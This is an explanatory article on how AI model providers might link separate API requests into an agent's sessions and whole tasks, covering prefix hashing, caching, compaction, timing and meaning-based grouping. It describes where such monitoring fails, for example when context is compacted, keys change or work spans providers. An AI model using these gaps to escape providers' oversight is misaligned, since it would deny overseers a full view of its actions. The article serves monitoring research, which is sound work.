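# Reconstructing AI agents' multi-step behavior from separate API requests

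## What a model provider sees of an agent's work

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, acting through tools such as a command line, a database or an email account. Usually one company, the deployer, builds or runs the agent, and another, the provider, runs the model. The agent sends requests to the model through the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. A single task can take hundreds of requests. They reach the provider one at a time, mixed with other customers' requests, and often have no label that links them to a task.

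Reconstructing an agent's behavior means working out which requests belong together and in what order they came. This can help providers enforce rules against misuse, look for malfunctioning agents and study how people use their products, because a single step, such as reading a file, can be hard to interpret without the steps before and after it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how an agent runs, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as the example. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's task, and sends it to the model. The response contains either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the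 prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until a response contains no tool call.

How much a provider can see of a tool's effect depends on where the tool runs. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, in most tool use on its platform the customer's own code runs the tool, and the model receives only the tool's description and whatever result the customer sends back. If an agent calls a tool named "issue refund" and the next request contains the word "done", the provider cannot see what happened in between, including whether any money moved. Web search and a few other tools run on Anthropic's servers. With these tools, a single request can cover several actions, such as multiple searches in a row, so the number of requests in a log may not match the number of actions the agent took.

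Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the company's main interface is stateless by default. The server keeps no conversation from one request to the next, so the customer sends the agent's full history every time. OpenAI describes its text generation requests as stateless too, unless the developer chooses a feature that stores the conversation. If the customer resends the full history and every step adds one page of text, the first request carries one page, the tenth carries ten, and the ten together carry 55. After n steps the total is n(n + 1)/2 pages, which grows roughly with the square of n.

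Bolin concedes that Codex resends the earlier conversation with each request. OpenAI offers a parameter that lets a request point to the previous response instead, but Codex does not use it. Stateless requests are simpler for whoever runs the server, and some customers have opted for zero data retention, which rules out storing the conversation that the parameter would need. Prompt caching limits the extra computation. The provider can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the text of an old one, so the Codex team tries to keep the earlier text unchanged. If the user changes folders halfway through, for example, Codex appends a message about the change. Each request therefore contains the one before it, and this repetition is the most obvious clue for joining them.

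A model can process only so many tokens (the word fragments into which it divides text) at once, so when a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex performs compaction, which replaces the full history with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the replacement was a written summary. Now OpenAI's server returns a list that includes an encrypted item, which preserves the model's understanding of the conversation in a form the customer cannot read. In both versions, the next request no longer contains the one before it.

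### What arrives with each request

Most of a request is content: instructions, tool definitions, messages, and earlier tool calls with their results. This content can reveal a lot about where the agent runs. For example, Codex includes a short message with the user's current folder, and in Bolin's example the folder's path contains the author's user name. Tool definitions can be just as distinctive when a company has written them for its own warehouse system, but thousands of unrelated users send nearly the same definitions when they come bundled with a popular agent.

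Besides the content of a request, the provider receives an authorization header with the customer's key and the network address of the connection, and its servers can record the arrival time. Since November 2026, Anthropic's customers can have the API refuse requests from addresses outside a list they specify, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, so the address is available when a request comes in. These details don't establish which task a request serves, because a company may run a thousand agents on one key, and all of them may reach the internet through one address. Requests that share a connection may also serve different tasks, since one persistent connection can carry several conversations in parallel, according to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*.

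Some agents label their requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attaches a session identifier to its requests and a second identifier to those from a subagent, meaning an agent that another agent has started to do part of the job. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists both identifiers, along with optional markers for the request that performs a compaction and for the first request after it. With such headers, reconstructing an agent's work takes little more than sorting the requests. Developers who write their own agents don't have to send these headers.

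A provider also does not keep everything it receives. By default, OpenAI retains abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automated classifiers, for up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and some other needs. If two related requests are made six weeks apart, the first will often have been deleted before the second arrives.

### Five levels of linkage

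Linkage means deciding which requests or sessions belong together. It covers five separate problems, and a provider can solve one without being able to solve another.

The narrowest kind of reconstruction is joining requests into a session, a chain of requests that share one growing context. Model-serving software already uses this unit. NVIDIA's *Session IDs*, written for its Dynamo software, tells developers to use one identifier for each chain of reasoning and tool use, so a planner and a research subagent can each have their own.

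Sessions must then be combined into a trajectory, the ordered record of everything an agent did on one task, across all its sessions and subagents. A subagent usually starts with a fresh context, so its requests may repeat nothing from the main session. NVIDIA adds a second label that identifies the parent session, which lets tracing tools rebuild the tree of sessions. This is easier when the provider also runs the harness, as Anthropic does in its Managed Agents service, because the provider's own software starts the subagents.

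Every request arrives with a key, so a provider knows which account sent it before linking it to any other request. Attributing a whole trajectory to one account or customer is harder when the trajectory runs over several accounts, or when one account serves many customers, as it does at a company that resells access. Anthropic lets such a company use a header to name the end user or business that a request serves. It introduced these user profiles in October 2026 so that it could restrict one end customer without cutting off the reseller's whole organization.

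Identifying the person or group behind an account requires a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns that used fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities for training other models. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a particular AI lab, with what it calls high confidence, based on correlated network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Such evidence of identity can be strong even when nobody has put a single agent's steps in order.

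The last problem, and the hardest for a single company to solve, is that activity can be spread across providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that people who misuse AI may turn to different models at different points in their work, and many ordinary deployers also mix models for price or quality. When those models come from different companies, each provider lacks the requests sent to the others and can't recover them by analyzing its own log.

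### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much independence people give their agents. One of its two data sources is the public API, which carries requests from thousands of customers' agents. Anthropic had no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had its model, Claude, judge each call on its own, scoring it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

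Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement, although Claude tended to find it where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible.

The classifier judged each call separately, but it had access to the call's system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) and the conversation up to that point, which a stateless request includes. It could not see what the agent did next, what happened in a subagent's separate context, or what compaction had removed. It also could not reliably tell real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

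Anthropic acknowledges that agents making many calls weigh more heavily in a sample of calls, so the percentages describe actions, not agents. Suppose every session contained 50 tool calls. The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible could then have occurred in as few as 0.8% of sessions, if those sessions contained nothing else, or as many as 40%, if no session had more than one. Only linking requests by session could narrow that range.

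Anthropic's other data came from Claude Code, where it could link requests across sessions and follow whole workflows. The median time the agent worked before stopping was around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. Anthropic could also follow users as they gained experience. Newer users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share passed 40% by the 750th session, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%.

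Each of these results depends on knowing where a piece of work begins and ends, or which sessions belong to the same user. The API data lack that information. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and in 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suspects that more of the complex tasks may come from experienced users, who supervise individual steps less closely, but it could not check this because it could not measure users' experience on the API. The Claude Code data are narrower in scope because people use the tool overwhelmingly for programming, and the patterns found there may not hold in medicine or finance.

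Anthropic avoids strong prescriptions at the end of the post, saying that measurement of agents in real use has only just begun. It first recommends that companies building models and products invest in monitoring after release. It repeats there that it cannot reliably link independent API requests into coherent sessions, which limits what it can learn about agents outside its own products. It calls linking requests while preserving privacy an important area for research and collaboration across the industry, but does not propose a method. It also advises against rules that would make a human approve every action, and would rather ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and step in. That advice makes the linking problem more pressing, since a person supervising an entire run needs some way to see all of it.

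Parts of Anthropic's API have changed since February. Message threads, in beta since November 2, 2026, let the API keep a conversation on the server, so that later requests send only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Claude models also return encrypted blocks of reasoning, which customers send back with the next request. On the newest models, the API now checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. A request that passes this check therefore continues or branches off from a conversation the model has already had.

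Anthropic introduced threads to improve speed and the check to protect its models from being copied, but both also link some consecutive requests more reliably than matching text can. Neither identifies a subagent's parent, and both have limited coverage. Threads are optional, the check covers all accounts only on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and customers can choose to have the blocks dropped.

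### An example with eleven requests

In an invented example, a deployer's agent is upgrading a web shop's payment software. Its main session consists of six requests to one provider, M1 to M6. After M2, the agent starts a subagent to go through old test results. This subagent makes three requests, A1 to A3, to the same provider under another key, and its findings come back in M4. The context is then too long, so the harness compacts it with a small model on the deployer's own machine, which adds no request to the provider's log. M5 starts from the resulting summary. After M5, the agent starts a second subagent to review the new code. This one sends two requests, B1 and B2, to a different provider's model, and its verdict comes back in M6.

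The first provider's log holds nine unlabeled requests. The right-hand column shows the truth, which the log lacks.

| Arrival | Key | What the request carries | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | Instructions, tool definitions, the task | M1 |
| 2 | first | All of request 1, plus a tool call and its result | M2 |
| 3 | second | Other instructions, a task about test results | A1 |
| 4 | first | All of request 2, plus further steps | M3 |
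| 5 | second | All of request 3, plus a tool call and its result | A2 |
| 6 | second | All of request 5, plus a tool call and its result | A3 |
| 7 | first | All of request 4, plus a report on the test results | M4 |
| 8 | first | Instructions, tool definitions, a summary of earlier work | M5 |
| 9 | first | All of request 8, plus a tool call and a code review | M6 |

A correct session-level reconstruction puts M1 to M6 in one group, despite the break between M4 and M5, and A1 to A3 in another. A correct trajectory-level reconstruction joins the two groups. The provider can look up the connection between them if one account holds both keys, but not if the deployer opened a second account for its subagents. In either case, the first provider cannot see B1 or B2. All it receives about the second subagent is one tool call and its result, both in M6.

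## Joining requests that repeat the same conversation

A provider can join an agent's successive requests by matching the text they repeat, even when the requests carry no label. *SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, wanted to spread agents' requests more efficiently over the machines that run a model, not to monitor agents. To study the traffic, they had to know which requests formed a session.

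### Matching the start of each prompt

The method cuts each prompt into blocks of 512 tokens and computes a hash of every block. A hash is a short code that is always the same for identical texts and almost never the same for different ones. This turns a long prompt into a short list of hashes, so a program can check whether one prompt begins with another by comparing their lists.

The records that Wang and colleagues used contain these hashes but no prompt text. They also give each request's arrival time, input and output lengths, trigger, user ID, and turn number. A user ID may stand for one person or a whole organization. The turn number is the request's position in its conversation, which a provider can work out by counting the earlier messages in the request.

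A request follows an earlier one from the same user if its turn number is exactly one higher and its list of hashes begins with the earlier request's entire list. All requests in the resulting chain get the same session ID. In pseudocode:

```
for each request r, in order of arrival:
    r.hashes = hash of each complete 512-token block in r.prompt
    look for an earlier request q where
        q.user == r.user
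        and r.turn == q.turn + 1
        and r.hashes begins with q.hashes
    if q exists:  r.session = q.session
    else:         r.session = a new session ID
```

The pseudocode skips any incomplete block at the end of a prompt. This is an assumption, made because the block's hash would change as soon as the next request added text to it.

Suppose M1, the first request in the payment-software example, has 6,000 tokens, of which the first 5,000 are instructions and tool definitions. It fills 11 blocks, with 368 tokens left over. M2 repeats all of M1, adds 1,000 tokens and fills 13 blocks. Its first 11 hashes match M1's and its turn number is one higher, so the rule joins the two. M4's list of hashes begins with the lists of M1, M2 and M3, and the turn number identifies M3 as its direct predecessor.

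*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) points out that 512-token blocks can hide a shared opening shorter than one block. They could also make different prompts look the same. If one user starts two sessions with the same 5,000 tokens of instructions, followed by different 60-token tasks, both first requests fill nine blocks, which contain only instructions. The second request of either session then matches both first requests, and the published rule cannot break the tie. A provider with the full text could compare the tokens after the ninth block. It could also check that the new request contains the model's reply to the earlier one, which would usually separate even two runs of an identical task.

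### Prompt caching as a clue

Providers that offer prompt caching already look for requests that begin with the same text. As a model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. These depend only on the text up to that point, so the provider can store them in a KV cache and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. A single request of 128,000 tokens takes up about 32 gigabytes of cache on Qwen3-32B, an open model of moderate size, so providers move older entries to slower storage or delete them.

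A large provider runs many copies of a model, and a router sends each request to one of them. Wang and colleagues designed a router to keep each session on the same copy without storing session records. If the turn number shows that a request starts a conversation, the router sends it to a copy with little work to do. For later turns, it checks how much of the prompt each copy has in its cache and chooses the copy with the longest match, which probably served the previous request. If even the longest match is much shorter than expected from the request's history, the router treats the cached session as lost and places the request as if it were new.

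This worked about as well as routing by session ID. In a test with 32 copies, the busiest copy carried on average 2.18 times the mean load, compared with 2.17 times with session IDs. However, those IDs came from the hash rule, so the test compares two ways of inferring sessions and does not show that either is correct.

A cache match also isn't enough for a monitor to link two requests, because it identifies only a copy of the model, which may be serving many sessions at once. To link them, the provider would have to record which request created each cache entry, which routing doesn't require.

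Cache matches also become less reliable as the time between requests grows. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 4,300 coding sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. Poor matches began to appear when requests were more than five minutes apart, and after an hour almost every request missed the cache. Over short gaps, cache matches are a good signal. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* compared the cache hits in the same data with its own estimate of how much text was reusable, and the two agreed within 2% for the 88% of calls that were less than a minute apart.

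The provider can keep hashes for as long as it chooses, and they are tiny by comparison. A prompt of 128,000 tokens produces 250 hashes, or 8 kilobytes if each takes 32 bytes. Wang and colleagues still consider it impractical for a router to match new requests against stored ones, because there are far more active sessions than copies of the model and the records would need constant updating. That objection seems weaker for a monitor that reads a log afterwards and doesn't have to place each request immediately.

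### Two hours of production traffic

The traces (records of traffic) come from two clusters that serve a commercial coding-agent subscription on Bailian, Alibaba's model platform. Both traces cover 10:00 to 12:00 on May 29, 2026. One cluster ran a model with roughly 280 billion parameters, and the other ran a larger model.

In both traces, more than 80% of prompt tokens belonged to openings that the model had already processed, so their cached state could be reused, assuming a cache that never deletes anything. In ordinary chat the share is 54 to 62%. About two thirds of the reuse came from earlier requests in the same session. Another 18 to 20% came from system prompts, which are the same for everyone who uses the same agent software. Much of the remainder came from subagents that shared their parent's context. About 90% of reuse occurred within roughly 100 seconds of the last request with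 the same text.

This suggests that most predecessors are easy to find, because they are recent and the next request repeats them. The figure for system prompts shows that two otherwise unrelated requests can share a long opening, so the rule requires a match with the whole of the earlier prompt.

The two-thirds figure depends partly on the reconstruction. If the rule wrongly split a session, any reuse across the split would count as reuse between sessions. Separately, Wang and colleagues call the figure a lower bound because they credit reused text to the session that first produced it. When a subagent repeats text it originally took from its parent, the reuse counts as the parent's.

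They report no test of the reconstruction against known sessions, so its accuracy is unknown. The reconstructed sessions are short enough to raise some doubt. They average 2.3 requests, compared with 33 in a public set of 610 Codex sessions that the researchers also used, and about 84 in the sessions collected by Zhu and colleagues. At 2.3 requests per session, about 43 of every 100 requests would have no predecessor.

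The sessions may really be short if subscribers ask for many small things. The two-hour window also cuts off anything that started earlier or ended later, and broken chains would lower the average too. The paper does not separate these causes. A provider could roughly estimate how many chains are incomplete by counting those that start with a turn number above one, since their earlier turns must be missing.

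### The rule applied to nine requests

The table shows the rule applied to the first provider's log in the payment-software example, assuming that one account holds both keys and that the rule treats the account as the user.

| Arrival | True label | Turn | Predecessor found | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | 1 | none | first |
| 2 | M2 | 2 | request 1 | first |
| 3 | A1 | 1 | none | second |
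| 4 | M3 | 3 | request 2 | first |
| 5 | A2 | 2 | request 3 | second |
| 6 | A3 | 3 | request 5 | second |
| 7 | M4 | 4 | request 4 | first |
| 8 | M5 | 1 | none | third |
| 9 | M6 | 2 | request 8 | third |

The rule produces three chains: M1 to M4, A1 to A3, and M5 to M6. It finds six of the seven links between consecutive requests in a session and misses the one from M4 to M5, where the harness compacted the context. M5 opens with the same instructions as M1, so their first nine hashes match, but after that the summary replaces the original conversation. M5's turn number also restarts at one.

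This is a false split, and there are no false merges. The rule also leaves the subagent's chain unconnected to the main session, because their instructions differ starting with the first block. The subagent has a separate key, but the result would be the same if all nine requests had used one key.

### What breaks a chain

Compaction breaks the chain of requests in most popular coding agents because they send the compacted context in place of the full history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists six agents that do this, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Zhu and colleagues looked for large, lasting drops in prompt length and found at least one compaction in 4.5% of Claude Code sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions. Sessions with any compaction had 3.7 on average, so a typical one would split into four or five pieces. Compaction happens when the context is nearly full, so it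 mostly affects long sessions, where a monitor would probably gain most from seeing the whole sequence.

A provider can sometimes rejoin the pieces. *QwenGyre* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, includes the record of one Claude Code task with 636 requests. To compact the main agent's context, the harness sent the model the existing history with a request to summarize it, and the summary then appeared in the first user message of the new context. A provider whose own model wrote the summary could search for that text in later requests and connect the two chains, although *QwenGyre* does not test this. Block hashes would help little because the summary sits at a different position in the new prompt and falls into different blocks. In the payment-software example, even the full text would not be enough, because the deployer's own model wrote the summary and the provider never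 saw it being written.

Agents also shorten their history in smaller ways. A prompt that is shorter than the previous one cannot contain all of it, so counting these cases in Zhu and colleagues' data gives a rough minimum for how often strict matching would fail. Prompts shrank at 0.39% of steps in Claude Code (about 0.2 breaks per session) and 3.43% in Codex (about 4.5 per session), though a few very long sessions raise the per-session averages. Only about one in six of the Codex reductions was a compaction. Most came when the user sent a new message.

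Some editing leaves much of the opening intact. In *ModHarness-RL* (2026), an agent tested on two benchmarks could draw 64 to 95% of its prompts from the cache when it only added text, and 58 to 72% when it compressed its history. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, describes a technique that removes old material only every few steps, so the opening stays the same in between. A looser rule that accepted long partial matches could keep some of these chains together, but it would also start to join unrelated sessions that share a long system prompt.

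A harness can break a match without removing anything, for example by changing the format of an earlier tool call. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by comparing whole messages. Instructions, user messages and tool results must match exactly, but a tool call only needs the same identifier and function name. The method excludes any history it cannot align reliably. Du and colleagues use it to train coding agents, but a provider that stores message text could make the same comparison.

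Forks are a different problem because they give one request several successors, which turns the chain into a tree. A user may return to an earlier point and give another instruction, or an agent may start several subagents with copies of its context. The hash rule can attach the branches, but it does not establish which one is the main line of work. It is also unclear how Wang and colleagues handled forked subagents. They count these subagents as separate sessions, but under the rule as written, a subagent would get its parent's session ID whenever its turn number was one higher.

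A subagent with a fresh context doesn't start with the same text as its parent, but other text may still connect them. In the Claude Code task, the instruction in the main agent's tool call matched the subagent's first user message, apart from the harness's automatic reminders. The same comparison might link M2 to A1 in the payment-software example, because the model's reply to M2 contains the instruction that starts the subagent.

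Limiting the rule to a single user can also cause errors. If the provider treats each key as a user, a session that changes keys halfway is split in two. A user ID based on the account would avoid this. Network addresses are a poor substitute because large customers at Bailian send their requests through proxies that hide where they came from. When a company puts thousands of people behind one account, false merges become more likely because each request has more sessions with the same opening that it could match.

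### What counts as a session

Wang and colleagues reconstructed sessions from production traffic, but Anthropic said in its February study that it had no reliable way to do this for its own API. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they refer to different things.

Wang and colleagues in practice treat a session as a chain of prompts in which each extends the last. Anthropic seems to have meant something larger, closer to a trajectory, since it drew its comparison with the whole workflows it could follow in Claude Code. It chose its method "rather than attempting to infer our customers' agent architectures", and the post doesn't report a failed attempt at prefix matching. Anthropic could probably have built many such chains, but it could not have used them to answer its questions about how actions combine over a whole task.

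Researchers who work on model serving don't use the word "session" consistently either. *Talaria* (2026) defines a session as one agent task, from the first model call to the final response. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) defines it as a conversation or task whose requests keep adding to a shared context. Both definitions group a simple agent's requests the same way, but they differ once the agent compacts its context or starts a subagent.

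The Claude Code task in *QwenGyre* shows how much the session counts can differ. Its 636 requests form ten paths, three from the main agent and seven from subagents. The hash rule would probably reduce these to eight sessions, because two of the paths are requests for a summary that branch off from an existing conversation. Under *Talaria*'s definition, the whole task is one session. This is a single, unusually complicated task, and most agents' work would break into fewer pieces.

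Training systems can tolerate such breaks because they have another way to identify the task. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts each agent itself and passes all of the agent's model calls through its own proxy. In a test, prefix matching merged 1,185 training items into 218. Compaction and subagents still started new chains, but the proxy had already recorded which run each call belonged to. A provider that receives unlabeled requests doesn't have that record.

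The consequences of a mistake also differ. When compaction prevents Wang and colleagues' router from recognizing a session, they call the failure benign, because little of the request would have been in the cache anyway. A provider that used the same links to enforce its rules could blame one agent for what another did. Anthropic may therefore have applied a stricter standard when it described its methods as unreliable.

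## Grouping requests by timing and subject

Matching repeated text leaves the payment-software agent's work in three unconnected chains. The provider still knows when each request arrived and can read what it is about. Web traffic researchers have used the same clues since the 1990s for sessionization, using rules to divide a log into sessions.

### The 30-minute rule

The best-known rule ends a session once a user has done nothing for 30 minutes. It goes back to *Characterizing Browsing Strategies in the World-Wide Web* (Catledge and Pitkow, 1995), a study of what 107 people at the Georgia Institute of Technology did in their web browsers over three weeks in the summer of 1994. People often left the browser open without using it, so the log did not show when a visit had ended. Catledge and Pitkow therefore started a new session after any gap of more than 25.5 minutes, which was one and a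 half standard deviations above the average time between events of 9.3 minutes. Later researchers rounded this up to 30 minutes.

Catledge and Pitkow derived the cutoff from the spread of the gaps and did not compare it with what the users were doing. Later tests gave mixed results. Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues recount in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014) that Jones and Klinkner found the 25.5-minute cutoff no better than chance at separating one search task from the next, while Montgomery and Faloutsos found that the choice of threshold made little difference to accuracy. *What's in a Session* (2010) found that the number and length of sessions changed steadily as the timeout changed, with no natural breaking point, and concluded that a simple timeout cannot define a web session robustly.

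Halfaker and colleagues disagreed. They took logs from seven systems, including Wikipedia, AOL's search engine and the game League of Legends, and plotted the gaps between each user's actions on a logarithmic scale. Most of the plots had two humps, one at around a minute and one at around a day. They fitted a bell curve to each hump and set the threshold where a gap was equally likely to belong to either. The thresholds ranged from 14 minutes between games to 335 minutes between questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. They recommend about an hour as a rule of thumb. This is good evidence that people work in bursts, but it doesn't show that each burst is one task.

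*Identification of User Sessions* describes a method that fits the threshold to each person's own bursts of activity. The method matched human judgments on 98% of session boundaries in extracts from AOL's logs. All of these methods start with a separate stream of events for each person, and they work best when that person does one thing at a time.

### Why inactivity is a poor guide to agents

Agents often work quickly and then wait a long time for a person. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analyzed traffic from several Microsoft 365 applications. One of them, a research agent, made 17 million model calls in 691,293 sessions over eight days. The median gap between calls in a session was 8.4 seconds, but 1% of gaps exceeded roughly 20 minutes, and the longest lasted 7.9 days. Waits for the user's next message made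 up 7% of the gaps but 93% of the idle time.

These calls carried session identifiers, so it is possible to calculate how often an inactivity rule would split a real session. Arya and colleagues wanted to know how long to keep a session's cached data, so they simulated deleting it after various idle periods and counted the calls that would arrive too late to use it. An inactivity rule with the same limit would wrongly split the session at each of those calls.

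| Idle limit | Share of calls arriving after it | False splits per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5% | about 11 |
| 15 minutes | 1.1% | about 28 |
| 5 minutes | 2.6% | about 65 |
| 1 minute | 10.0% | about 247 |

A 30-minute limit would therefore cause between 11 and 28 false splits per 100 sessions. The rate may be higher for coding agents. In the data that Zhu and colleagues collected from Claude Code and Codex, 10% of waits for a human lasted more than 20.6 minutes and 1% lasted more than 13.9 hours. An average session had about nine user messages, and so several opportunities for a long wait.

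A longer limit would prevent many of these splits, but it would not prevent false merges, which are the bigger problem when many agents share an account. The research agent's calls averaged about 25 per second. If they all came from one account, there would probably never be a 30-minute gap between calls, and the 30-minute rule would merge nearly 700,000 sessions into one.

### Assigning queries by meaning

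*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a log from DeepResearchGym, an open search API that other people's agents use for research. The API's operators can see each query but not the agent's prompt or memory. The log covers June to December 2025 and contains 14.44 million requests from 558 network addresses, an average of nearly 26,000 per address. It has no session labels, so the researchers had to group the requests into sessions themselves.

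Agents can send several queries in parallel, so Ning and colleagues considered a time limit unreliable on its own. They let several sessions stay open at each address and assigned every new query to the one it continued best in meaning:

```
for each query q, in order of arrival:
    best = the active session from q.address
           whose latest query scores highest with q
    if best exists
       and score(best.latest, q) >= 0.5
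       and q.time - best.latest.time <= 10 minutes:
        add q to best
    else:
        start a new session with q
```

The score comes from a small neural network. To train it, the researchers sampled about 200,000 queries and paired each with the query nearest in time from the same address. They asked GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, whether an agent would naturally use both queries for the same research task. Another model turned each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the network learned to predict GPT-5 nano's answers from the two embeddings. It matched those answers for 94.19% of the pairs held out of training.

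The procedure produced 3.97 million sessions, 48% of which contained a single query. Within sessions, 89% of gaps between queries were shorter than a minute. Among pairs that the network classified as continuous, only 0.92% were more than 10 minutes apart, so the time limit seems to cut few real links. The paper doesn't specify which pairs the 0.92% figure is based on. If they were the nearest-in-time pairs from the training procedure, long gaps would be rare on any busy address, even if agents there took long pauses.

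The accuracy figure also needs to be interpreted with caution, because it measures agreement with the answers of a language model, GPT-5 nano. Nobody knew which agent had sent which query. The model was asked to decide whether two queries served the same task, so if two unrelated agents were researching the same question, its instructions called for grouping their queries together.

Mistakes also become more likely when more sessions are open, because the procedure compares a query with each of them. Suppose the network wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated pairs, and an agent starts a new task at an address with 20 open sessions. If the errors are independent, the chance that the network wrongly matches the task's first query to at least one session is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Ning and colleagues don't report the rate of wrong acceptances separately, so the real risk could be much lower or higher.

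As a further check, they read 100 random sessions. They excluded four unusually long ones, and each of the remaining 96 centered on a single objective. This is reassuring about crude false merges, although one would most expect those in long sessions. It is very little evidence about false splits, because half of a research task looks just as coherent as the whole.

The reconstructed sessions give some idea of how hard the matching is. In about 32% of steps between queries, the second query nearly repeated the first, with an average similarity of 97%. In another 37%, the agent moved to a different aspect of the topic, and the average similarity was 55%, compared with 12% for random pairs of queries. These figures may omit steps where an agent changed direction more sharply, because the later query could have been placed in a new session.

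A model provider has more text to compare in each request than a search service, whose queries may contain only seven or eight words. However, comparing whole prompts could mostly measure whether two agents run the same software, so it would make sense to remove the shared instructions and tool definitions first.

Subject can also help divide a session that holds several tasks. Cloudflare's *Detecting API abuse automatically using sequence analysis* (2023) describes an hour of traffic in which 88,000 sessions contained 260 million API requests, about 3,000 per session. Cloudflare found that a session identifier was not enough to define a meaningful sequence, so it had to look for several sequences within each session. Similarly, a developer might finish the payment upgrade and then ask the same agent to redesign the home page without opening a new session.

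### Event logs without case labels

Process mining, which uses software records to study how organizations work, has a similar problem. A bank's log may show that someone received, checked and approved a loan application. To follow one application, an analyst needs every event to include a case identifier, such as an application number. When the records come from several systems, the identifier is often missing, and the analyst has to work out which events belong to the same case.

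Bayomie, Di Ciccio and Mendling (2022), in *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization*, sort existing methods for assigning events to cases by what they need besides the event log. Methods that need only the log cannot handle processes that repeat steps or run them in parallel. Others require a model of the process, rules for matching the events' data, or a measure of how similar two events are. One earlier method could handle only a few dozen cases.

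Their own method takes a process model and a set of data rules, such as a rule that the loan type must stay the same throughout a case. It assigns the events to cases, then repeatedly changes the assignment and compares the results. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse assignment, which helps it avoid getting stuck. It ranks assignments first by how well the cases follow the process model, then by how well they satisfy the data rules, and then by how similar each activity's duration is across cases.

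An analyst can group requests from a finished log, but a monitor may need an answer while the agent is still working. *Correlating Unlabeled Events at Runtime* (Helal, 2020) presents a method that labels events as they arrive and gives each identified case a trust percentage. A provider could use these percentages to act only on the more certain links. The method needs a process model and data on how long tasks take.

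### Tracing software services

Engineers who run large websites face the problem at much higher speed. One click may trigger requests to dozens of small programs, called microservices, which send further requests to others. Developers usually trace these requests by adding code, known as instrumentation, that passes an identifier along with them. *TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover the links between requests from their timing, without changing the services.

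TraceWeaver starts from a map of which services call which others, and in what order. For each request that arrives at a service, it lists the outgoing requests the service could have sent to handle it. These must begin after the incoming request arrives and finish before the service replies. Several candidates usually remain, so TraceWeaver estimates how long the service typically takes to send a request and searches for the combination that best fits those estimates, using each outgoing request only once.

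For example, suppose a service receives requests at 0 and 5 milliseconds and sends two requests onward at 7 and 9 milliseconds. However the requests are paired, the average delay is 5.5 milliseconds, the difference between the average departure time (8) and the average arrival time (2.5). Pairing the requests in order gives delays of 7 and 4 milliseconds, and the other pairing gives 9 and 2. The ordered pairing scores better because its delays are closer to the average. TraceWeaver then uses its best pairings to improve its estimate of the delays, and repeats the process.

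Ashok and colleagues recovered 93% of traces correctly on test applications, compared with 70% for the best existing method. On records from Alibaba's services, accuracy was 80 to 99%. Alibaba had kept only 0.5% of its traces, so the recorded requests were too far apart to be a difficult test, and the researchers moved them closer together to imitate heavier loads. Accuracy fell as more requests overlapped. TraceWeaver also calculates a confidence score for each service, which had a correlation of 0.89 with actual accuracy.

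The table shows how well the main assumptions in the two fields suit agents.

| Assumption | Field | Does it hold for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps follow a known process or map | both | Mostly not, because the agent chooses its next step |
| An activity takes a similar time in each case | process mining | No. The command tool in Zhu and colleagues' data took anywhere from milliseconds to minutes |
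| Some details stay the same throughout a case | process mining | Often. Examples are a folder path or a project name |
| Every successful request gets a response | service tracing | Yes, for requests to a model |
| Work started by a request ends before the reply to it | service tracing | Only if the main agent waits for the subagent's result |

TraceWeaver's way of estimating delays would work poorly for agents. It works in the example because every incoming request leads to one outgoing request. But most requests from an agent start no subagent, so the two averages would describe different sets of requests.

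The agent loop provides a very small process model, in which a tool call is followed by its result. If a chain ends with a tool call and no result, it is probably incomplete, and a continuation may be elsewhere in the log.

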